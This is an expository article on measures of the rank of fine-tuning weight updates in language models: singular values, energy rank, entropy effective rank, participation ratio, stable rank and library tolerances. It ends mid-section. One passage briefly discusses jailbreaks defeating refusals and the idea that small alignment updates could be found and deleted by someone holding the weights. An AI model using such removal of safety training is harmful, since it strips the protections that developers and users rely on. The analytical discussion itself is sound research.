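# Choosing a Rank Measure for Fine-Tuning Weight Changes

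## Weight changes, singular values and the question of rank

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, refuses some requests or works through a mathematics problem. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model, called weights, and researchers often summarise the change by its rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. Published findings differ widely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that weight changes from reinforcement learning had ranks above 99% of the maximum. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single direction of such a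 change recovers nearly all of the gain in reasoning.

Both results can hold at once, because "rank" in this literature stands for several different quantities. Telling them apart takes a little linear algebra.

### The update to a weight matrix

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, is a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying vectors by tables of numbers called weight matrices. The vector $x$ is the model's current representation of a token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives a new vector, $Wx$, that goes on to the next step. Some of these matrices belong to the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the others to the MLP block, which processes each token separately. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured seven matrices per layer, for a total of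 168 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and 252 in the larger Qwen3-8B.

The update to a matrix is the difference that fine-tuning made:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Since $W_{\text{after}}\,x = W_{\text{before}}\,x + \Delta W x$, the update is a matrix in its own right, which acts on the same input and adds its output to the old one. It therefore makes sense to study $\Delta W$ alone. (In the fine-tuned model $x$ has usually shifted too, because the earlier layers changed as well.)

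The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs can fill. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a point on the same line. The maximum rank, $r$, is the matrix's number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

### Singular values, energy and the closest low-rank matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

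Each $v_i$ is a unit vector in the input space, and each $u_i$ is a unit vector in the output space. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_i$. Each piece multiplies the amount of the input that lies along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. When a paper refers to "a direction of the update", the phrase means one such piece. By convention, the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, starting with $\sigma_1$.

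A toy update with two rows and two columns shows all of this:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 1)$ becomes $(4, 4)$, four times as long, and $(1, -1)$ becomes $(2, -2)$, twice as long. So $\sigma_1 = 4$ and $\sigma_2 = 2$, and the two matrices on the right are the rank-one pieces.

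The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here $16 + 4 = 20$. It always equals the sum of the squared entries, here $9 + 1 + 1 + 9$. The strongest direction of the toy update holds 16/20, or 80%, of the energy. The Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the square root of the energy, about 4.47, and measures the overall size of the update. The spectral norm $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is $\sigma_1$, here 4, the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input.

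Strict rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and it is nearly useless for real updates. If we change the toy matrix to have 2.01 on the diagonal and 1.99 elsewhere, its singular values are 4 and 0.02. The first direction holds 99.9975% of the energy, but the strict rank is still two. Even slight noise during training is enough to make the smallest singular value nonzero. As Altaf points out, real updates have full rank in this sense. Researchers therefore use softer measures, which either count the singular values above some cutoff or weight them by size.

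How much does one lose by keeping only the strong directions? Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, answered this for psychologists, who had tables of test scores and wanted to explain them by a few underlying abilities. They asked which matrix of rank $k$ lies closest to a given one, where the squared distance is the sum of squared differences over all entries. They first showed that the best candidate can share its singular directions with the original. The squared distance then shrinks to $\sum_i (\sigma_i - \mu_i)^2$, where the $\mu_i$ are the candidate's singular values and only $k$ of them may differ from zero. The cheapest choice is to match the $k$ largest $\sigma_i$ exactly and drop the rest, which leaves a squared error of

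$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2 .$$

For the toy update, the best rank-one approximation is the matrix of twos, with a squared error of 4. Setting the second row to zero also gives a rank-one matrix, but its squared error is 10. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Lecture 11*, proves that the same truncated matrix is also the best approximation in the spectral norm, where the error is $\sigma_{k+1}$.

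The theorem gives every entry of the matrix equal weight, but some entries affect a language model's output more than others. Suppose that all inputs to the toy matrix lie along $(1, -1)$. The full update adds $(2, -2)$ to the output, but the best rank-one approximation adds nothing, even though it keeps 80% of the energy. Finding out whether a truncated update preserves the model's behaviour therefore requires running the model. Researchers do this with a truncation test, in which they decompose each $\Delta W$, keep the top $k$ pieces, add them to the starting weights and evaluate the result.

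Cai and colleagues also rescale the kept piece so that its norm matches that of the whole update. They write "L2 norm", which must mean the Frobenius norm, because the spectral norms already match and the step would do nothing. The rescaling can be large. If the top direction holds 4% of the energy, the factor is $1/\sqrt{0.04} = 5$, so the test model contains that direction at five times its strength in the trained model.

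### Where updates come from

Developers usually fine-tune in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model typically writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer, for instance by executing code. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) calls the second kind verifiable rewards.

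The open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards, in that order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A finished model of this kind has undergone at least three weight changes, each with its own starting point, and the rank of one is weak evidence about the rank of another. The labels also need care because Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, while Mukherjee and colleagues list it among their RL algorithms.

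At any of these stages a developer can let every weight move, which is full fine-tuning, or can cap the rank of the update in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the standard way of doing the latter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original $m \times n$ matrix and trains two thin ones, $B$ with $c$ columns and $A$ with $c$ rows, whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

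The rank of this product cannot exceed $c$, which Hu and colleagues write as $r$. GPT-3's attention matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, so a cap of four reduces the trainable numbers per matrix from about 151 million to about 98,000. Hu and colleagues conjectured that useful updates have a low "intrinsic rank", and found that a cap of one or two could be enough even at this size.

A LoRA update has low rank because we limit its rank before training, so we cannot learn anything about training by measuring it. LoRA's success shows that a good low-rank update exists, but full fine-tuning may well reach a different update.

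### Why the rank might matter for alignment

Much of the interest goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should then be enough to tune it.

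"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" bases its claims on model outputs. After a model with 65 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 1,000 chosen prompts and answers, human judges rated its responses as good as or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 on 43% of the test prompts. "Alignment" here mostly meant answering helpfully in a consistent style, and the experiment is much better evidence about style than about safety. Only 13 of the training prompts involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

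If alignment adds so little, its effect on the weights may also be small and orderly, which one would expect to appear as a low-rank $\Delta W$. Altaf describes this as the natural reading, in which low rank suggests a small, targeted change and full rank suggests a diffuse one. A small change might be shallow, so that a clever prompt could get around it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) is motivated by a related concern, that jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) easily remove alignment. Someone with access to the weights might also be able to undo a small change by finding and deleting the few directions that matter. On the other hand, a small change would be easier to audit, because there would be only a few directions to inspect.

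Low rank alone doesn't make an update small, easy to undo or easy to interpret. Rank doesn't measure size. Multiplying an update by a thousand leaves its rank unchanged, though the model would almost certainly stop working. Anyone who has the starting weights can subtract an update of any rank, and Hu and colleagues switch between tasks this way. Low rank would help an attacker undo an update only if the attacker lacked the starting weights and had to get the update's directions from somewhere else. A single direction can also affect many behaviours, so an auditor would still find a short list of directions hard to interpret.

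### Three different questions

Arguments about low-rank alignment often slide between three questions that need different measurements.

Counting the singular values above a small cutoff measures how many directions the update touches. Full fine-tuning tends to touch almost all of them. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found that 97% of the singular values exceeded a hundredth of the largest. The near-maximal ranks reported by Mukherjee and colleagues are also counts of this kind.

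An update can have some energy in every direction and still put most of it into a few. In the same SFT update, the top direction held 4.2% of the energy on average, which is a large share for one direction among hundreds but still leaves over 95% to the others. "Nearly full rank" and "concentrated" both describe that matrix fairly, and a reader who sees only one of these descriptions will probably misunderstand it.

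Finding how few directions or parameters a behaviour needs takes an experiment. No formula in the singular values can give the answer, because it also depends on which inputs reach the matrix and on what later layers do with the outputs. A truncation test, like the one by Cai and colleagues, checks whether part of the update that training found is enough to produce the behaviour. Training under a cap on directions or parameters, as in LoRA, checks whether any update within the cap is enough. A behaviour could pass the second test and fail the first if full fine-tuning spreads a change over hundreds of directions when one could have carried it.

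Need does not have to be a matter of directions at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. Its supporters had pointed variously to how few examples a model needs, how few parameters, or how far a good prompt alone will go. They propose to measure all of these in bits, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it has access to the model's weights $\theta$:

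$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Nobody can compute this minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some of their mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks. They also found that pretrained models typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and that post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Post-training may add little information yet make what the model has learned much easier to access.

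One of their program types contains a small compressed dataset and a few lines of code that fine-tune the model on it. If that code trains every weight, the program is still tiny, but the $\Delta W$ it produces will most likely have nearly full rank. High rank is therefore not evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Low rank can support the hypothesis, but only if $\Delta W$ also passes a truncation test. A rank-one piece of an $m \times n$ matrix can be stored as $m + n$ numbers, so a few such pieces that preserve the behaviour are themselves a short program.

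## Five rank measures worked on one example

The softer measures give different results because they weight strong and weak directions differently. In an invented example, a 1,000 × 1,000 update has a spectrum (the list of a matrix's singular values) with $\sigma_1 = 10$ and the other 999 values equal to 1. Its energy is $100 + 999 = 1{,}099$. The strongest direction accounts for 9.1% of that, and the other 999 split the rest equally. The rank of this matrix ranges from 11 to 1,000, depending on the measure.

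### Threshold count and energy rank

The threshold count is the number of singular values that reach some fraction $t$ of the largest:

$$N_t = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i \ge t\,\sigma_1 \,\}$$

This measure counts the directions that are more than negligible next to the strongest one. The idea comes from numerical computing. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) describes the usual practice there, which is to set the smallest singular values to zero and count the rest. Altaf uses $t = 0.01$, which puts the cutoff at 0.1 in the example, so all 1,000 directions count.

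With $t = 0.1$ the cutoff is exactly 1, so the count is 1,000 if we include values equal to the cutoff and 1 if we don't. Exact ties are rare in trained models, but many singular values can lie close to the cutoff, and then a modest change in $t$ changes the count a lot. Altaf tried three cutoffs on SFT updates of two small open models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the count fell from 97% of the maximum rank at $t = 0.01$ to 89% at 0.05 and 79% at 0.1. For SmolLM2-360M it fell from 95% to 76% and then 46%. The two updates look almost the same at the first cutoff and very different at the last, so a threshold count means little without its cutoff.

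The energy rank replaces the cutoff on single directions with a target for their total:

$$k_{0.9} = \min \Big\{ k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 \ \ge\ 0.9 \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2 \Big\}$$

By the Eckart–Young theorem, $k_{0.9}$ is the lowest rank at which any matrix can approximate the update with a squared error of at most 10%. In the example, the target is $0.9 \times 1{,}099 = 989.1$. The strongest direction contributes 100, which leaves 889.1 to come from directions that contribute 1 each. That takes 890 more directions, so $k_{0.9} = 891$.

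Altaf credits Biderman and colleagues with applying this measure to weight updates. They reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that holding 90% of the energy in a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update.

The 90% energy rank cannot exceed about $0.9r$, because the strongest $k$ of the $r$ directions always hold at least a share $k/r$ of the energy. A flat spectrum of 1,000 equal values scores 900, so a score of 891 is within 1% of the maximum, even though it is well below 1,000. Energy is also a squared quantity, so the discarded part of the update, with 10% of the energy, has a Frobenius norm that is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the whole update's.

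### Entropy effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, were working on signal processing problems in which one adjusts some parameters until a matrix loses rank. Strict rank jumps between whole numbers, so standard numerical methods, which follow slopes, cannot minimise it. The usual alternative was to shrink one chosen singular value, but this requires knowing the right rank beforehand, reacts strongly to noise and ignores the rest of the spectrum. They proposed a number that varies continuously and uses every singular value:

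$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{r} q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The sum in the exponent, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided into shares. With $k$ equal shares, the entropy is $\ln k$ and its exponential is $k$. If the $k$ shares are unequal, both values are lower. Roy and Vetterli proved that eRank lies between 1 and the strict rank. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the strict rank when all nonzero singular values are equal.

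Write $S$ for the sum of the singular values, here $10 + 999 = 1{,}009$. The entropy then simplifies to $\ln S - \frac{1}{S}\sum_i \sigma_i \ln \sigma_i$. The 999 weak directions drop out of the second term because $\ln 1 = 0$:

$$\ln 1{,}009 - \frac{10 \ln 10}{1{,}009} = 6.9167 - 0.0228 = 6.8939, \qquad e^{6.8939} \approx 986$$

So a direction ten times stronger than the others hardly affects eRank, because the shares $q_i$ come from the singular values themselves, and the strongest direction contributes only 1% of their sum.

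We could just as well compute the entropy from the energy shares $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, write the definition with $\sigma_i^\gamma$ in place of $\sigma_i$, note that $\gamma$ is typically 1 or 2, and choose 1. With $\gamma = 2$ the example gives

$$\ln 1{,}099 - \frac{100 \ln 100}{1{,}099} = 7.0022 - 0.4190 = 6.5831, \qquad e^{6.5831} \approx 723$$

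Changing the exponent alone takes the result from 986 to 723, so a paper has to state which exponent it uses. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, as long as the final step raises that same base to the power of the entropy.

The exponent $\gamma = 2$ fits better with the other measures, which all use energy or can be restated in terms of it. The case for $\gamma = 1$ is mainly that it is the original definition and makes results comparable with published ones. Roy and Vetterli interpret eRank using a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. Suppose a random signal has variance $\sigma_i$ along direction $i$, and we take $R$ independent copies of it. Multiplying one component from each copy in every possible combination gives $r^R$ products, but for large $R$ only about $\text{eRank}^R$ of them matter, so each copy has on average eRank significant dimensions. A variance of $\sigma_i$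 is a slightly odd assumption for a weight update. If the inputs to $\Delta W$ vary equally in all directions, its outputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$ along $u_i$, and the same argument leads to $\gamma = 2$. Real inputs don't vary equally in all directions, so neither exponent describes what a model's later layers receive.

### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

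Physicists have long used this formula to estimate how many atoms take part in a vibration, and economists use the sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is. To see what it does, pick two units of energy at random and ask how likely they are to belong to the same direction. The probability is $\sum_i p_i^2$. With $k$ equal directions it would be $1/k$, so its inverse is the number of equal directions that would produce the same rate of coincidence. In the example,

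$$\text{PR} = \frac{1{,}099^2}{10{,}000 + 999} = \frac{1{,}207{,}801}{10{,}999} \approx 110$$

The fourth powers explain the sudden drop. The strongest direction contributes 10,000 to the denominator, and the other 999 together contribute 999.

Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

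This gives $1{,}099 / 100 = 10.99$, or about 11. The update contains as much energy as 11 directions of the top strength would.

The measure comes from work on matrices too large to load into a computer's memory. Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from large matrices*, proved that a random sample of roughly $\text{sr} \times \log \text{sr}$ rows is enough to approximate such a matrix, if long rows are more likely to be chosen. This bound omits factors that depend on the accuracy required, and it does not depend on the matrix's dimensions. The allowed error is a fraction of $\sigma_1$, so it makes sense to measure everything else against the strongest direction.

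They also pointed out that small changes to the matrix barely affect stable rank, unlike strict rank. Suppose the 999 weak singular values started at 0 and noise raised them to 0.01. Strict rank would jump from 1 to 1,000, while stable rank would rise from 1 to $100.0999/100$, or about 1.001.

A drawback of stable rank is that it depends heavily on the largest singular value. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column of a matrix can raise its stable rank, although it can never raise its strict rank. Their example has the same form as the spectrum here. If we write the update as a diagonal matrix with one 10 and 999 ones, deleting the column that contains the 10 raises stable rank from 11 to 999.

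Stable rank seems to depend less on the top direction in real updates than in the worked example. When Altaf removed the top direction from each matrix of the Qwen2.5-0.5B update, the average stable rank rose only from 9.7% to 12.6% of the maximum. These matrices have several strong directions, whereas the worked example has only one.

The table below shows the results, before and after the largest singular value doubles to 20. The last column gives Altaf's averages for the Qwen2.5-0.5B update, as a percentage of each matrix's maximum rank.

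| Measure | $\sigma_1 = 10$ | $\sigma_1 = 20$ | SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, $t = 0.01$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 97% |
| eRank, singular values ($\gamma = 1$) | 986 | 961 | 82% |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 861 | 54% |
| eRank, squared values ($\gamma = 2$) | 723 | 252 | not reported |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 12 | 38% |
| Stable rank | 11 | 3.5 | 10% |

Doubling the top singular value does not change the threshold count and changes the ordinary eRank by under 3%, but it cuts the participation ratio to about a ninth and stable rank to about a third. The measures in the top half of the table are therefore poor at showing whether training made one direction dominant. They are better at showing whether the weak directions have disappeared.

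The real update has a much lower energy rank than the example (54% against 89%) and a much higher participation ratio (38% against 11%). Its singular values decline gradually, whereas the example has one large singular value and the rest are small and equal. The example is useful because we can calculate the measures by hand, but it is not a typical update.

### The Rényi family

Several of these formulas are special cases of one. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy by adding an adjustable order $\alpha$. Taking the exponential, as before, gives a whole family of effective ranks:

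$$R_\alpha = \Big( \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every nonzero share contributes $p_i^0 = 1$, so $R_0$ is the strict rank. The threshold count is its practical version. At $\alpha = 2$ the exponent outside the bracket is $-1$, which gives the participation ratio.

The other two cases need a limit. Near $\alpha = 1$, write

$$\ln R_\alpha = \frac{\ln \sum_i p_i^\alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

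As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both go to zero, because the shares add up to 1. The ratio of their slopes there is $\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{-1}$, which is the Shannon entropy of the energy shares. So $R_1$ is the entropy rank with $\gamma = 2$. For very large $\alpha$, the largest share dominates the sum, and the formula approaches $(p_1^\alpha)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which tends to $1/p_1$, the stable rank.

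For the worked spectrum the family runs as follows:

| Order $\alpha$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_\alpha$ | 1,000 | 926 | 723 | 110 | 24 | 11 |

The steepest part lies between orders 1 and 2 because the result shifts there from depending mostly on the many weak directions to depending mostly on the single strong one. Apart from a common factor, the strongest direction adds $100^\alpha$ to the sum and the other 999 add 999 in total. The two contributions are nearly equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, where $100^{1.5} = 1{,}000$.

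The numbers in the table fall from left to right, and they would do so for any matrix. To see this, rewrite the formula:

$$\frac{1}{R_\alpha} = \Big( \sum_i p_i \cdot p_i^{\alpha - 1} \Big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

The right-hand side is the power mean of order $\alpha - 1$ of the shares $p_i$, with each share weighted by itself. Order $-1$ gives the harmonic mean, order 0 the geometric mean, order 1 the ordinary mean, and infinite order the largest number. For 1 and 4 with equal weights, these are 1.6, 2, 2.5 and 4. A higher order gives large numbers more influence. As $\alpha$ increases, the average share therefore rises and its inverse $R_\alpha$ falls, unless all the nonzero shares are equal, in which case both stay constant.

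So we learn nothing from an update's stable rank being lower than its participation ratio. Altaf makes this point about the whole family of measures. A paper that presents the contrast between a high direction count and a low stable rank as a discovery about fine-tuning has shown only that the spectrum isn't flat. The informative comparison is of one measure across different matrices, such as an update and a random matrix of the same shape.

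The gaps between orders carry some information. Because $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at least $p_1^2$, the participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank. A participation ratio near this limit means that one direction accounts for nearly all of $\sum_i p_i^2$. In the example, the limit is $10.99^2 \approx 121$ and the participation ratio is 110. With ten equally strong directions and nothing else, both measures would be 10.

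Roy and Vetterli's original eRank and the energy rank do not belong to this family. The eRank applies the order-1 formula to the shares $q_i$ instead of $p_i$. It always lies between $R_0$ and $R_{1/2}$, here 1,000 and 926, so it behaves much like a direct count. The energy rank has no fixed position relative to the family. It is far above the participation ratio in the worked example (891 against 110) but below it for a flat spectrum (900 against 1,000).

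### The default tolerance in software

Many researchers never choose a cutoff at all. They call a library function that returns "the rank" of a matrix, and the function applies a default. In PyTorch, the library in which most researchers build language models, the default cutoff for an $m \times n$ matrix is

$$\tau = \max(m, n) \times \sigma_1 \times \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the machine precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer's number format can represent. Computing singular values introduces rounding errors that grow with $\sigma_1$ and the size of the matrix, so a direction whose true strength is zero tends to come out slightly above zero. The cutoff is meant to discard such directions. As Ipsen and Saibaba explain, MATLAB uses the gap between $\sigma_1$ and the next larger representable number instead of $\varepsilon\sigma_1$. Its cutoff can therefore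 be lower by up to a factor of two.

The format fp32 uses 32 bits per number and has $\varepsilon = 2^{-23}$, about 0.00000012. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in models with several billion parameters,

$$\tau = 2^{12} \times 2^{-23} \times \sigma_1 = \frac{\sigma_1}{2{,}048} \approx 0.0005\,\sigma_1$$

The function counts a direction even if it is 2,000 times weaker than the strongest one and holds about four million times less energy. Altaf's 1% cutoff is about 20 times stricter. Double precision (fp64) has $\varepsilon = 2^{-52}$, which would lower the default cutoff by a factor of about 500 million. The rank of an update can therefore change if someone converts the file to another format before computing it.

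Language models usually come in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so that $\varepsilon = 2^{-7}$, or about 0.008. For the same matrix the formula then gives

$$\tau = 2^{12} \times 2^{-7} \times \sigma_1 = 32\,\sigma_1$$

No singular value can exceed 32 times the largest one, so the formula would give every such matrix rank zero. The same happens whenever the longer side is at least 128, or at least 1,024 in fp16, the other common 16-bit format.

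Converting the weights to fp32 before the calculation gives a cutoff that looks sensible but can be too small. The fp32 value of $\varepsilon$ reflects only the rounding errors of the new calculation. If the weights were previously rounded to bf16, their entries already contain much larger errors that the default cutoff doesn't account for.

In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the default cutoff by ten for a similar reason: they thought it should exceed the rounding error from computing the update. Their method, LIFT, trains only about 5% of a model's weights, and they wanted to know whether its updates had a higher rank than LoRA's. They found ranks far above LoRA's and close to those of full fine-tuning.

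Multiplying the default by ten is sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and the cutoff still depends on the matrix's shape. LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models Liu and colleagues measured, has attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. In fp32, ten times the default is 0.49% of $\sigma_1$ for the attention matrices and 1.3% for the MLP matrices. This difference does no harm when comparing LIFT with full fine-tuning on the same matrix. Comparing the ranks of attention and MLP updates would be riskier, because the MLP cutoff is almost three times as high relative to $\sigma_1$.

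Altaf notes that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the tolerance they used to compute their near-maximal ranks. If they used the fp32 default, their result means that nearly all directions have singular values above about 1/2000 of the largest one. This can be true of almost any distribution of energy, including one in which a single direction holds most of it.

### What papers mean by "effective rank"

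"Effective rank" sounds like a technical term with one definition, but recent papers use it for at least four different quantities.

Wu and colleagues define effective rank as the exponential of the entropy, as Roy and Vetterli did. The worked spectrum has an effective rank of 986, or 723 with squared singular values, which Wu and colleagues mention as the other usual choice.

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small language models, with 31 million parameters, on invented facts and then fine-tuned them to change some of those facts. They defined the effective rank of the full fine-tuning update as the rank at which 95% of the difference was captured. If "difference" means energy, this is an energy rank, and the worked spectrum scores 946. Their description does not settle whether they squared the singular values, which matters when the spectrum falls quickly. If each singular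 value is half the one before, three directions are enough to capture 95% of the energy, but reaching 95% of the plain sum takes five. Changing a single fact gave effective ranks below 40, out of a possible 256, and larger edits gave much higher ones. Iofinova and Alistarh concluded that these estimates did not help in choosing a rank for LoRA.

Other authors use "effective rank" to mean stable rank, which is 11 here. Ipsen and Saibaba list both "effective rank" and "numerical rank" as other names for stable rank, and Rudelson and Vershynin called it "numerical rank" when they introduced it. "Numerical rank" is also ambiguous, because most software manuals and Mukherjee and colleagues use it for a threshold count, which is 1,000 here.

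Liu and colleagues use "effective rank" more loosely. Their method, LIFT, replaces each original weight matrix $W$ with a low-rank approximation, then uses it to choose which weights to train. They tested which rank for the approximation gave the best accuracy on arithmetic problems, and the best rank tended to be lower for larger models. They suggested that larger models may have a smaller effective rank per layer because they can spread the same knowledge over more capacity. Here the term describes which setting worked best and has no corresponding formula in the singular values. It also concerns $W$, not $\Delta W$. LoX, a method that aims to make safety training harder to undo, also ties the term to behaviour, specifically how safely the model responds.

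The term "intrinsic dimension" has a similar problem. In the fine-tuning literature, it means a number of trainable parameters. Ipsen and Saibaba use it to mean the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, and they define it only for certain symmetric matrices. If the worked example is a diagonal matrix, this gives $1{,}009/10$, or about 101.

The citation next to "effective rank" is often the quickest clue to which measure a paper uses. A citation to Roy and Vetterli usually means the entropy measure, and one to Rudelson and Vershynin means stable rank. If the paper also reports the top direction's share of the energy, $p_1$, a reader can check a single matrix, because its stable rank must equal $1/p_1$. For example, if the top direction holds 5% of the energy, the stable rank is 20, so a reported "effective rank" of 700 must be a different measure. The check fails on averages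 over many matrices, because the average of $1/p_1$ is generally not one divided by the average of $p_1$.

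## What rescaling and reshaping do to each measure

Doubling every entry of an update doubles all its singular values, so each keeps its share of the total and its ratio to $\sigma_1$. The five measures depend only on these shares or ratios, so none of them changes. A count of singular values above an absolute cutoff does depend on scale. In the update with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a count of 1,000. Dividing the update by ten reduces the count to 1, and dividing it by a hundred reduces it to 0.

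Scale invariance lets us compare updates of very different sizes. Among the released models that Altaf measured, the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by 0.3% of their Frobenius norm, while the training that produced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed them by 156%. Scale invariance also means that the measures contain no information about size. The instruct and coding versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B have threshold counts of 99% and 98%, yet the first update is 7.8% as large as the starting weights and the second is 89% as large. A paper that reports a rank should therefore also report $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$.

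Rotations of the input or output space have no effect either, because they don't change the singular values. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) gives an example involving whole weight matrices rather than updates. In networks that trained only their singular directions, stable rank stayed fairly constant. When only the singular values could change, stable rank fell throughout training and test accuracy was the lowest. Evidently, a network can learn a lot while the stable rank of its weights barely changes.

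### Uneven rescaling

Multiplying some directions by more than others is another matter. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, and multiply it by a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{1 + 1}{1} = 2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{sr} = \frac{100 + 1}{100} = 1.01$$

Strict rank stays at 2, because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes it. The threshold count at 1% also stays at 2. The ordinary eRank falls to 1.36, the participation ratio to 1.02 and the 90% energy rank to 1.

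Ipsen and Saibaba prove that an invertible multiplication can raise stable rank to its maximum or bring it arbitrarily close to its minimum. Rotating the inputs to line up with the singular directions and dividing each direction by its own nonzero $\sigma_i$ makes all the nonzero singular values 1, so stable rank equals strict rank, its maximum. If every direction except the first is also multiplied by a small number $\alpha$, the stable rank of a matrix of strict rank $k$ becomes $1 + (k-1)\alpha^2$, which approaches the minimum of 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

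If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the multiplier's largest singular value to its smallest, multiplying by it can raise or lower stable rank by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$. A diagonal multiplier whose entries range from 0.8 to 1.2 has $\kappa = 1.5$, so it can change stable rank by a factor of at most 2.25. With $\kappa = 10$ the bound is a factor of 100, and some matrices come close to that limit. If the 1,000 × 1,000 example is a diagonal matrix, dividing its first column by ten turns it into the identity and raises its stable rank from 11 to 1,000.

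### Rescalings that leave the model unchanged

This matters in practice because researchers routinely multiply weight matrices by diagonal ones, which they can do in many places in a transformer without changing its output.

Before an attention or MLP block reads a token's representation, most current models normalise the vector to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Call the normalised vector $\hat{x}$ and put the gains on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The weight matrix receives $D\hat{x}$, and $W(D\hat{x}) = (WD)\hat{x}$. We can therefore store $WD$ in place of $W$ and set every gain to 1. Researchers call this folding, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out the algebra. The folded update is

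$$W_{\text{after}}D_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}D_{\text{before}} = \Delta W\, D_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}}\,\Delta D .$$

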